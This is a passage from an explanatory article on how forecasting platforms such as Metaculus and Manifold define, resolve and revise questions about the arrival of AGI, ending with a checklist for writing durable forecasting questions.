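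It has since added many narrower questions. One asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and resolved as No. A series of others covers the world five years after AGI. In October 2026, 28 forecasters expected 39.7% of Americans to have jobs at that point, compared with about 60% in recent years, and 168 forecasters put the chance of human extinction by then at 1%.

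These questions are closer to what most people want to know than an Atari game is. But each measures time from the arrival of AGI, so somebody still has to determine when that was. If the recorded date is late because nobody had run a test, "five years after AGI" might be eight years after it actually arrived.

The same difficulty affects the question on how long after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive. In October, its median forecast was 28.1 months, which still put superintelligence before the first "general AI". Metaculus tells its moderators to avoid questions that depend on other questions, because misunderstandings can pass from one to the next.

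Metaculus also publishes indexes that combine several questions on a broad theme, such as readiness for AGI. Whoever creates an index chooses the questions and gives each a weight, and the forecasts produce one score between −100 and 100. An index doesn't depend on a single definition, but someone who disagrees with the weights has little reason to trust the score.

### The rules for new questions

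Metaculus would probably send the weak question back for revision under its current rules. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* require a title that doesn't mislead readers about the conditions. They also leave it to Metaculus' administrators to decide how a question resolves, whereas the weak question gives its author and two experts a vote on disputed cases. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough, and a disputed Turing test would take longer than that to judge.

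For the most important questions, roughly the top 1%, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to choose the answer that fits best. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus can find a replacement. A replacement would have helped the Manifold traders whose judge deleted his account.

Metaculus also advises moderators to be wary of questions that depend on whether somebody says particular words, because a public figure under pressure tends to choose vague words. The remarks by OpenAI's president at Astra's launch are a good example. The GPT-5 question broke this guideline, though its 30-day limit gave OpenAI little time to say anything ambiguous.

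Careful rules reduce the number of failures but don't eliminate them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They built an AI system that drafts questions and discards those that look ambiguous, which kept 1,499 out of 14,073. A human checked 100 of those kept and found three that needed annulling, two of them because the source named in the question didn't publish the necessary data. All of these questions were due to resolve within about three months, whereas a question about AGI can stay open for decades, which gives its sources more time to disappear.

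### Repair or comparability

Before changing an open question, Metaculus' administrators consider whether the change would be fair to people who have already forecast. They are most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, contradicts itself, or omits a detail they can add without changing its meaning much. Otherwise they may leave the text alone and annul the question if it proves impossible to resolve. Metaculus says it typically notes changes on the question page and in the comments.

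Removing the weak question's limit on SAT exams doesn't fit this policy well. The question had been open for at least four years, the limit was clear, and removing it changed what a system had to do. So did removing the strong question's minimum score for every subject. Both old rules were bad, and Metaculus may have thought that a question nobody could ever resolve was worse than an unfair edit.

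Editing a question mainly causes problems for people who read the forecast as a trend. Old forecasts can stand for years, so the median after an edit combines answers to the old text with answers to the new one. If the median moves six months earlier, a reader can't tell whether AI improved or the question got easier.

Opening a new question avoids this, but the new question starts with no past forecasts. Forecasters also have to find it, and newspapers may keep quoting the old one, as happened with Barnett's long Turing test.

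A compromise is to run the old and new versions of a question together for a while. Suppose the same people forecast on both for three months, and their median is March 2028 under the old text and June 2027 under the new. The new wording then moves the median nine months earlier, and readers can allow for that when comparing forecasts made before and after the change. Statistical offices do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index. The correction would be rough, because the gap could shrink as AI improved, but it would be better than a break in the series that readers can't see. It is unclear whether Metaculus considered this before it edited the 2020 questions.

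A question is easiest to fix before anyone has forecast on it. The creator of one Manifold market on the year of AGI told people not to trade yet and to keep asking about difficult cases until they were satisfied with the definition. He leaned towards defining AGI as an AI system that could take over a remote worker's job, and decided that passing a long Turing test would be necessary but not enough.

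### A checklist for a durable question

- Choose a title that promises no more than the conditions do. Readers took the weak question's original title to mean machines that could do any job.
- Specify the setup, including the harness, the number of attempts and whether a game may pause. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness, and people can still argue about Krug's video.
- Use conditions that outsiders can check. Nobody outside OpenAI could count the SAT exams in GPT-4's training data.
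- Keep some of the tasks secret until the test. A developer could train one model for all four of the weak question's tests, which have been public since 2020.
- Make sure that an excellent candidate could pass, and leave room to measure a better one. MMLU's wrong answers put its ceiling close to the pass mark, and METR ran out of long tasks.
- Name a substitute for any contest, source or judge that might disappear. The Loebner Prize ended soon after the weak question came to depend on its format.
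- Find someone to run the test, and set a date for it. No one has published results for all four of the weak question's tests on one system.
- Keep the decision away from people who gain from it. An AI company can settle some markets with a press release, and a Manifold creator bet on a market that he was going to judge.
- Collect a forecast for each condition as well as for the whole list. The weak question's median moved almost 17 years in a year, and nobody could tell which condition forecasters had changed their minds about.
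- Leave the text alone once people have forecast on it, and open a corrected version beside it if necessary. The median for the weak question now mixes forecasts made with the SAT limit and without it.
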